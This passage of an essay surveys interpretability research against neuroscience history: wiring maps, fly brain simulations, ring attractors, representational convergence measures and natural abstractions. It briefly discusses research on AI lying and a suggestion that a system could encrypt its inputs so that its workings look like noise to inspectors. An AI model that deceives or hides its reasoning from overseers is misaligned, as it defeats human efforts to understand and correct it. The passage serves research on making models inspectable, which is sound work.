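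The experiment is discouraging for anyone who hopes to record everything and let statistics find the explanation. It's less damaging to the empiricists in interpretability, because Jonas and Kording didn't try what Olah and his colleagues did with curve detectors, which was to read the connections of one small circuit by hand. A researcher could try all four combinations of inputs on a few transistors and learn that their output is off only when both inputs are on. Several such groups, wired together, add two binary digits. Noticing this would take some arithmetic but no theory of computers. Jonas and Kording thought that somebody who understood binary numbers, and could control the inputs and outputs of part of the chip, might find an adder. People who search a network for goals don't yet have anything as clear as binary addition to recognise.

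### Maps that predicted something

Much better maps appeared in 2024. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million connections in the brain of one female fruit fly. They acknowledged that some neuroscientists had long doubted the value of such diagrams, partly because nobody had been able to make one.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) then turned the map into a simulation of about 127,000 neurons. They treated all the neurons as identical. When one fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of connections between them. The voltage leaks away unless more signals arrive, and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Separate work had predicted which neurons excite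 others and which inhibit them. The strength of a single connection was the only number in the model that didn't come from the map or earlier research.

When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the brain to the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, as it does when a real fly starts to feed. This response depended on the details of the wiring. When they repeated the simulation 100 times with the connection strengths shuffled, the motor neuron responded only once.

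They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in simulation and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the 95 types that it predicted would not. The model was right about 95 per cent of the types, but predicting that none would cause extension would have been right for 87 per cent. The model's success in identifying 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension is better evidence for it. Across 164 predictions of various kinds, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent without this experiment.

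Some of the predictions were new. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons helps attract flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both. In another test, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connected to the same cell, one through 103 connections and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although someone reading the map by eye would have expected both to activate it. The difference is perhaps because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the cell.

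The model often failed where it lacked something. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so it can't represent a neuron that works by quieting another that is normally active. It also omits the slower chemical signals that complicate research on the worm.

This is strong evidence that a map can do more than its critics expected, even with a very crude theory of neurons. But Shiu and colleagues started with more than the map. They chose feeding and grooming because biologists already knew which neurons sense the relevant stimuli, which ones drive the movements and what the fly is doing when it makes them. Without that knowledge, they wouldn't have known which neurons in their whole-brain simulation to activate or watch. The model also predicts what happens without describing a procedure, so Marr would probably have said that the behavior still needed to be explained.

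Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined theory with a wiring map. They built an artificial network with the connections of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in videos. Training set 734 other properties, such as how quickly each type responds. The simulated cells came to respond much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. The researchers took the connections from the map and supplied the top level themselves, as a guess about what the circuit was for.

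The theory of motion detection is older than the map. In the 1950s Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt watched how beetles turned in response to moving patterns, and proposed that the visual system compares the signal from one point with a delayed signal from its neighbour. The two signals coincide when an object moves in the right direction. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, point out that such models simulate motion detection well, but that the neurons responsible were long hard to identify. When they mapped the inputs to one set of motion-sensitive cells, they found a more complicated arrangement than the one in the simple models.

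Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, went furthest in reasoning from structure to function. He predicted from the wiring alone that six types of cell in the fly help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines and edges. No experiment had yet tested these predictions when he published them. He could make them partly because vision scientists had studied how other animals detect orientation for sixty years, so he knew what a circuit for detecting it might look like.

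Researchers have also begun to record the neural activity that a wiring map leaves out. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published data on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its members had recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and mapped more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion connections. One of the first results was that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even in different layers or areas. Theorists had expected something like this since the 1940s, and smaller experiments had supported it, so the new data mainly confirmed and extended an old idea.

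Krakauer still doubts that people will get explanations from connectomes by looking at them, which he compared to reading tea leaves. He told Rutt that a connectome is better thought of as a library, which scientists consult once they have a hypothesis. The fly studies mostly fit this description, although in the case of the taste neurons, the connectome contained something nobody had thought to look for.

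### Grids and rings

Two discoveries about how animals keep track of where they are show observation and theory each taking the lead.

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues in the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser recorded single neurons in rats running around a large enclosure. Each neuron fired in many different places, which formed a regular triangular lattice covering the whole floor. The researchers called these neurons grid cells. Neuroscientists already knew that cells in a nearby region fire when a rat is in one particular place, and the Mosers' group was looking for the source of that signal, but no theory had led them to expect this pattern. Theorists have since proposed several explanations of how it arises and what the brain uses it for.

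The other discovery concerns heading, the direction an animal is facing. In the mid-1990s several theorists proposed that a brain could store its heading in a ring of neurons. Give each neuron a preferred direction θ, and let the strength of the connection between neurons i and j be, for example,

w = −1 + 2 cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Neurons that prefer the same direction excite each other (w = 1), those a quarter-turn apart inhibit each other (w = −1), and those that prefer opposite directions inhibit each other more strongly (w = −3). Active neighbours therefore keep each other active and silence the rest of the ring, leaving one bump of activity. Since the strength of a connection depends only on the difference between the two neurons' preferred directions, the bump can settle anywhere on the ring. It stays there until signals about turning move it.

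In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded brain activity in flies walking on a ball in a virtual-reality arena. A doughnut-shaped structure in the brain showed a single bump of activity, which moved around the ring as the fly turned and persisted in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman and other colleagues used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, and the original disappeared, as expected if the neurons compete in the way the theory describes.

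But recordings came before theory here as well. In 1984, James Ranck reported neurons that track a rat's heading, and theorists proposed the ring to explain them. Other researchers later found the predicted mechanism in a very different animal.

Grid cells are evidence that people can discover an important concept without a theory. The ring supports the more modest claim that a theory helps people recognise what they have found. Because of the theory, Seelig and Jayaraman had a good idea of what the bump was when they saw it, and of which experiment to do next. Grid cells were easy to recognise as important because their triangular pattern is so conspicuous, though people still had to work out what the cells were for. We have no reason to expect a goal in a neural network to be as conspicuous.

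### Easier than a brain

Although neuroscientists have found brains very hard to understand, Olah thinks interpretability researchers can do better because neural networks are easier to study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists their advantages. They can record every neuron in a network, without noise, as it responds to millions of inputs. They know the strength of every connection as well as the wiring. They can switch neurons off, set them to any value or rewrite a single connection. They can also share exactly the same network, so when one researcher finds a car detector, others can study the same neuron, whereas neuroscientists have to start again with each new animal.

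Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah counted about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with roughly 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. The millions of features in Lindsey and colleagues' stand-in for Claude suggest that this advantage shrinks in large language models.

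Olah's remaining advantage is that researchers can generate pictures that excite an artificial neuron, as they did for the curve detectors. In 2021 he doubted that neuroscientists could do the same using an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, since a picture might excite the stand-in because of quirks the brain doesn't share. Ding and colleagues have since answered much of this doubt by showing such pictures to the mice whose neurons they had modelled.

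In 2026, Olah made the comparison to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. He argued that if people can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either, according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026), written by a neuroscientist in the audience. The writer agreed with Olah but thought he had misjudged listeners who cared more about animals than about intelligence in general.

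Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages with their chip, including perfect recordings, the complete wiring and the ability to interfere with any part, yet their analysis still didn't show how it worked. Their access made experiments easy to run, but didn't help them choose which to run or interpret the results. Because they already knew the right answer, though, they could see that their methods were failing. They recommended that neuroscientists first test their methods on systems that are already understood, and some interpretability researchers now do something similar with networks into which they have built known mechanisms.

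### From a pattern to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare mistakes in neuroscience and interpretability. They think interpretability researchers are repeating much of the history of neuroscience, and they set out the steps between finding a pattern and knowing a mechanism. They argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. Researchers should then establish that the system uses the information they have found, what the part containing it does, and how the parts work together.

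Brains, like networks, can contain information that they don't use. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify it.

Showing that a part matters doesn't reveal what it does. If researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird sings much worse, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is. Experiments on language models can have the opposite problem, because the models sometimes compensate for a missing part, which makes it look less important than it normally is.

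Hu and colleagues' example of how parts work together also shows, on a small scale, an intention surviving interference. Mice learned to wait briefly before moving. During the wait, neurons on both sides of the brain carried activity that predicted which movement was coming. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity later returned to what it would have been without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't return before the wait ended. Evidently, either side could hold the plan and restore it to the other. If a network stored a goal in this way, a team might delete it from one place, see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that it had never been there.

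These experimenters found a plan in a brain without a general theory of agency. But they had trained the mice and knew the plan was to move one way or the other, so they only had to find where the brain stored it.

The steps don't require a definition of a goal until researchers ask what a part does. Hu and colleagues say researchers should then state the operation they think the part performs and work out what else would follow if they were right. Anyone who calls a pattern in the maze network a goal therefore has to explain what goals do that landmarks don't. Neuroscientists have run into problems by skipping this step. In the 1990s researchers found neurons in monkeys that fired both when a monkey performed an action and when it watched another individual do the same thing. Many people concluded that these "mirror neurons" understood the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object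 that nobody had done a separate behavioural test to show that the monkey understood anything. Scientists had taken the word "understood" from their description of the animal and applied it to a cell.

Marr's advice would be to settle first what the network computes and why. This is harder for a trained network than for an owl, which obviously needs to find mice. Developers know what they rewarded in training, but the maze network ignored the cheese they had rewarded it for reaching. People searching for goals look inside a network hoping to learn what it is for, which Marr wanted scientists to know before they looked. They can still propose several answers, as Jeffress and his successors did with procedures for locating sounds, and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

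He and colleagues try this approach on deception. At the top level, they ask what would count as lying for an AI system, what purpose lying would serve and when a model would be capable of it. In 2024 they thought that interpretability researchers had mostly studied implementation and neglected these questions. That favours more theory, but the successful theories in neuroscience were about locating a sound, detecting motion or keeping track of a heading, and the theorists didn't first have to say what an animal is.

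Hu and colleagues' final suggestion is to look for what stays the same when the details change. The same procedure sometimes survives as a language model trains or as developers make it larger, even though different components carry it out. Jonas and Kording also thought comparing several processors would have helped. Chip designs arrange transistors differently, but nearly all chips add, and someone who had never heard of an adder might have noticed what they had in common.

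## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers could train many neural networks separately and look for concepts that recur, much as Jonas and Kording wanted to compare processors. If networks with different designs and training data all form the concept of cheese, researchers can identify it from what the networks have in common, without a theory of which concepts to expect.

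Olah and colleagues meant something like this by universality. Recurrence across models would also help with the unstable dictionaries that sparse autoencoders produce, since a feature that depends on one random seed is unlikely to appear in another model. Researchers call the tendency of separately trained networks to represent the same things in similar ways representational convergence. They now have much more evidence for it than in 2020, but also good reasons to think that the usual measures exaggerate it.

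### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because the fortieth neuron in one need not correspond to the fortieth in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from a toy network and a small language model, that networks trained from different random seeds learn the same features, but that the directions of those features match only after researchers rotate one network's activation space to align it with the other's.

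The usual solution is to compare how the networks relate inputs to each other. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and check whether those that are close together in one activation space are close together in the other. One popular measure is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, let S_A(i) be the k inputs closest to it in network A, and S_B(i) the k closest in network B. The score for that input is the share of neighbours the networks agree on,

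|S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

and the overall score is the average over all inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that each network represents six things by a single number:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | van | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

With k = 2, the cat's nearest neighbours are the dog and the horse in both networks, so it scores 1. The dog, the van and the bus also score 1. The horse is closest to the dog and the cat in A but to the car and the van in B, so it scores 0. The car has one of its two neighbours in common between the networks, so it scores ½. The average is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Two unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 here, so 0.75 is less impressive than it looks.

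Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures overall geometry instead. Researchers subtract the average from each network's activations and calculate the dot product for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two resulting tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree badly. Suppose one network puts a cat and a dog at 0 and 1, a car and a van at 10 and 11, and an apple and a pear at 20 and 21, and another network swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruit. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1 the overlap is a perfect 1. But CKA is 0.25, because it also depends on the distances between unrelated things.

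### Shadows on the wall

The best-known claim about convergence is the proposal by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a sleeping cat and a sentence describing the cat are like two shadows of the same event. The hypothesis is that a good enough learner would recover much the same model of reality from photographs as from sentences.

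Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks by checking, for each of 1,000 photographs, how many of its ten nearest neighbours two networks had in common. Networks that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak networks did. The researchers then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, giving the picture to the image network and its caption to the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image networks.

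The score only reached 0.16, though, so the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is far above the chance level of about 0.01, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a major difference. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They thought it was too strict, because it may not matter whether networks place an orange and Bill Gates the same distance apart. That seems fair, but a shared model of reality would presumably include how unrelated things are arranged, and the overlap score doesn't measure that.

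In one of their smaller experiments, they measured how often pairs of colours appear near each other in photographs, then arranged the colours so that those that often appeared together were close. Language models trained only on text arranged the names of colours in roughly the same way, and both arrangements resembled how people perceive colour.

### Do bigger networks only look more alike?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that network size inflates similarity scores. When a network has many neurons compared with the number of test inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

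To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave them a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They then converted each raw score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

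Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's quality was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting a best match can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA kept its direction, so they think the question of convergence in overall geometry is still open. They also examined the proposal in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that networks share a larger structure,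 the shortest set of links joining all the inputs. About 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour measure with k = 1.

A collection of 1,024 pictures may also be too small. If it contains only two cars, any reasonably good network will make them neighbours. In a collection of millions, an image network might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches it with another of the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Under the same test, pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Image networks and language models continued to agree when k, the number of neighbours compared,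 grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when researchers judge them by their reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, though agreement between images and text remains well below agreement within either.

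The comparison between language models matters more for interpretability, because researchers mostly want to apply findings from one language model to another. Koepke and colleagues report encouraging results here. They gave six language models from different families detailed captions of photographs from a single narrow category, and repeated this for many categories. The models agreed closely on which captions were more alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

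### Translating without a dictionary

Embedding models turn a text into a vector that represents its meaning. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to translate one model's vectors into another's without using any pairs of vectors that the two models had produced from the same text. Similarly, if you had two maps of the same country without place names, and one was upside down, you could still match the towns by the pattern of distances between them.

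They trained a translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages. They trained a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and trained the translator to produce vectors that the second network would classify as real. They also trained the translator so that a vector translated there and back would return to where it started, and texts with similar vectors before translation would still have similar vectors afterwards.

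The researchers tested the translator on new texts by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the right one than to any of about 8,000 others. It was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Three of the models had been built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation, so those pairs prove little. But the translator also did well between models with different origins. For one such pair, it was right 95 per cent of the time both on passages like those in its training data and on tweets, but only 8 per cent of the time on medical records. The shared geometry is real, but a translator that learned it from one kind of text may do badly on another. Attempts to recognise a goal might likewise fail in situations unlike those already studied.

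### One dictionary for several models

Jha and colleagues matched whole texts, but reading concepts from a network requires matching features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features from different models' autoencoders when the features activated on the same words, then checked whether the paired features were arranged in similar ways.

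Lan and colleagues compared features from the middle layers of two models in Google's Gemma family, and the similarity depended on the measure. A measure that allows for rotating and stretching the feature spaces gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. One that compares the distances between features gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. The researchers had usually kept only about 20 per cent of the feature pairs, after removing those that responded to punctuation, had no top words in common or shared a feature with another pair. Some of the discarded features may represent concepts that only one model has. But Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features, so a failure to match might come from the autoencoders instead.

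Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided matching by training a single dictionary for four small language models from different developers. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but each feature had to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary captured 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did.

The training rewarded shared features, which somewhat weakens this result. Each model's feature strengths had to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. Ognev and colleagues then ran a better test, in which they froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model with a different architecture. The old features described the new model 97 per cent as well as an autoencoder made specially for it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar success with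 a dictionary trained on four models and tested on a fifth.

If this works for larger models, researchers could label a feature once and look for it in every new model. They could also reply to the claim that people can't find the right units without theory, because the units would come from what several networks have in common. The assumptions built into autoencoders would still affect those units.

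### Same world or same internet?

Language models may agree because they learned from much the same text. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement about categories is expected because the models' internet data overlaps. Huh and colleagues concede that AI researchers tend to build systems that resemble people and to run them on the same hardware, so the systems could converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

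Researchers found neurons much like InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors in the visual cortex of mice, which don't learn to see from internet photographs. This is the best evidence that shared training data isn't the only reason features recur, and it suggests that some recur because of what the world is like. But those detectors are among the simplest features in an image network, and nobody can do the same check for the concept of a promise.

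Researchers who want to understand the next language model hardly need to know why separately trained networks share concepts, because that model will probably learn from similar text. Convergence caused by training on human text might even be convenient for them, since the shared concepts would be ones that people already have. It would be a bigger problem for researchers who want to predict the concepts of a system that learns mostly from its own experience.

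### Same answers, different workings

Networks could share concepts and still use them in different computations. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), researchers trained thirty small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All thirty networks always answered correctly. The researchers tested every set of units in each network to find the smallest set that carried the answer. That set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

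They did the same with GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one where Kristi gives somebody a mango. GPT-2 small needed three of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Five models with the same architecture but a different training recipe needed only two.

Two networks can have different numbers of parts and still use the same method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes strong universality, in which networks share detailed representations, from weak universality, in which they share an algorithm but encode it differently. If only the weak kind holds, someone who understood one model completely might still have to start again with the next.

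Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a test for whether two networks use the same algorithm that doesn't require first working out what the algorithm is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether each variant's activations are more like those of its original or those of the other network. The pair scores 1 if the variants are no closer to their originals than to the other network, and 0 if they are always closer to their originals.

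Sun and Toneva first tried this in a case where they knew the answer. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, built each algorithm into a network, and made a hundred variants of each network. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but sorting networks averaged only 0.01 with counting networks.

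They then compared language models on sentences like the one about the mango. The average similarity score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two families. Earlier researchers who studied these models by hand had also found that each family used its own circuit. The method still requires researchers to choose a task and find out which parts of the network matter for it, but it lets empiricists group networks that work in similar ways before they have any theory of how those networks work.

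The differences may be greatest in the layers that determine what a network does. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity between models (measured by CKA) was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activations predicted whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. The first figure is probably inflated, because they didn't correct for size and untrained networks scored even higher with each other than trained ones did. But width alone doesn't explain the drop, because a language model's layers normally all have the same width.

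### The concept of cheese and the wish for it

Suppose developers train one network to control a mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and another in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-right corner. Both networks might represent walls, corners and cheese in exactly the same way, even though only the first mouse seeks the cheese. Researchers who compared the networks would find the shared concept of cheese, but they couldn't tell from it which mouse seeks the cheese.

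In Altair's terms, the evidence for convergence is about an agent's model of the world, not its values. One reason to expect networks to develop similar models is that they all have to predict the same world. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more tasks should have more similar representations. That argument doesn't extend to goals, because developers can reward whatever they like, and two systems with equally good models of the world can use them to pursue opposite goals.

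Ognev and colleagues found a mild version of this gap in their shared dictionary. A feature usually responded to the same kind of text in every model, and strengthening it pushed every model towards the same concept. But when they scored how strongly each feature was tied to a model's input and to its output, the scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models. They concluded that the models partly differ in how they use a shared feature. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity scores can't settle what a network represents, and that researchers have to look at how a representation works within the whole system. That seems even more true of goals, since something is presumably a goal because of how the system uses it.

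None of these studies tested whether networks converge on goals. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closest because it compares networks that predict how an action will change a situation. But a network that predicts what will happen if the mouse turns left need not prefer any outcome. The paper calls convergence in such predictive networks "largely unexplored".

Such a test could ask whether networks end up with the same goal, or whether networks with different goals store them in the same form. The second question matters more to the dispute over theory. Suppose researchers trained twenty mice to seek twenty different objects, and found that all the networks contained the same kind of structure, differing only in which object it specified. The researchers would have learned what a goal looks like, at least in mice of this kind, by comparing networks without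 first defining a goal. If each network stored its goal differently, comparison would not have helped, and the case for having a theory before trying to recognise a goal would be stronger. Either way, the researchers would need to know what each mouse was seeking before they looked inside its network.

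## Can mathematics say which concepts are there to be found?

Researchers can measure how far separately trained networks share concepts, but the measurements don't explain why they share them or predict which concepts the next network will contain. John Wentworth proposes that the world makes some concepts much more useful than others, so anything that has to predict the world ends up with them. If he could prove this and work out which concepts they are, interpretability researchers would know what to look for before they examined a network.

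John Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The claims are that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts, that these are mostly the concepts humans use, and that they mostly summarise information that is still relevant far from its source.

One of his reasons is how quickly children learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and everything else. A learner with no preference among them would need roughly 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right one, but a baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore favour some concepts before they hear the words for them. This is good evidence that humans start from similar concepts, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because babies also have similar brains.

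### Three numbers for a box of gas

Wentworth's standard example is a sealed box of gas. Even if an observer measures every molecule's position and velocity almost perfectly, each collision multiplies the remaining error. For billiard balls, he says, the error roughly doubles each time. At that rate, an error of one part in a billion would ruin predictions of the molecules' motion after about 30 collisions, which a molecule in ordinary air undergoes in a few billionths of a second.

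Collisions can't erase the total energy, though, because they only pass it from one molecule to another. They also leave the number of molecules and the volume of the box unchanged. Soon only these three numbers help anyone predict the gas. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at the same three numbers, however differently their minds worked.

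He generalised this in what he calls the telephone theorem. In a long chain of systems where each affects only the next, the amount of information about the first system can fall along the chain but never rise. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Any information that survives must then pass from link to link almost perfectly, as energy does. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, gave the first full proof. They also pointed out that the theorem describes only what happens infinitely far along the chain, whereas most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. The speed of a spinning gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy.

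### Two runs of a coin

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell now use a definition that doesn't need infinite distances. A latent is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent Λ natural over the parts of a system if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once you know Λ, the parts tell you nothing more about each other. For two parts,

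P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means you can still work out Λ when you leave out any one part. With two parts, either must be enough by itself. For more than two, the 2025 paper uses a stricter version in which each part must be enough by itself.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any one chunk, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in another.

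A coin of unknown bias shows how the conditions can hold approximately. The parts are two runs of 1,000 tosses each. If the first run has 600 heads, you should expect about 600 in the second. But if you already knew the bias, the first run wouldn't help you predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because each run reveals the bias to within a few percentage points. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, for example, typically gives between 585 and 615 heads in 1,000 tosses.

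Other quantities meet only one of the conditions. The complete record of the first run mediates trivially, because it leaves nothing more to learn from that run. It isn't redundant, though, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second run. Whether most tosses came up heads is nearly redundant, since the answer is usually the same for both runs, but it doesn't mediate. Most tosses came up heads in a first run with 600 heads and in one with 900, yet we would expect very different second runs to follow them.

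Wentworth and Lorell measure such failures in bits. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen the second run has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of coins that are within about 0.03 of fair, because their winner is hard to predict.

Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two fair coins land the same way 90 per cent of the time. The first coin's result mediates between the two, but the second coin leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that result. Only a constant could be read with certainty from either coin, and a constant explains none of the connection between them. If much of the world is like these coins, the theory will be of little use there.

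### What Alice can promise about Bob

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant quantity. Suppose Λ mediates between two parts, and you can read some other quantity from either part. Given Λ, the two readings are independent, yet they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so Λ must determine the reading.

If the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion. The remaining uncertainty is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. For the coin, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first run, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

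Wentworth and Lorell use this to show when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents, both of which mediate between the parts. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem Bob's latent determines it, so her concept is a function of his, even if he knows a great deal that she doesn't. If his latent is natural too, each determines the other.

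Natural latents are also the only ones for which Alice can have this guarantee. For all she knows, Bob's latent is the complete record of the first part, or of the second. Her latent can be a function of his in both cases only if each part alone is enough to recover it, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice is a researcher and Bob is a neural network, the theorem implies that the network contains the information in her concept, even if nobody has looked inside. But the assumptions are demanding. The researcher and the network must divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, and the network's latents must account for everything that connects the parts. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes a loophole in which arguably small differences between two agents' predictions allow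 large failures of translation. The agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, but testing predictions about a rare event might take a very long time.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the information may be impossible to extract in practice. Chan and colleagues give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but, as far as cryptographers can tell, infeasible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent under a theory that only counts bits. Wentworth made a similar point on AXRP, saying that a system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt the result and still behave perfectly. He expects training to favour more robust arrangements, but he has not proved it.

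### Starting from the world or from the mind

Wentworth calls the work described so far the territory-first route, because it studies what makes a summary suitable for a physical system, with almost no reference to minds. The 2025 update lists what this route still lacks. Natural latents specify what information a concept must carry, but give little guidance on how to represent it. They might pick out pressure, volume and temperature as the quantities that matter in a gas, but they wouldn't supply the law that relates the three. They also don't explain how to fill in realistic molecular detail when only the summary is known.

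Wentworth also wants to know why people describe so many systems, such as electronic circuits, with diagrams of parts joined by lines. A commenter suggested that the reason is human limitations. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need a vast number of arrows and no one could follow it. If that's right, some of what looks natural about human descriptions comes from how little people can keep in mind at once, and a system with a bigger memory might not find the same descriptions natural.

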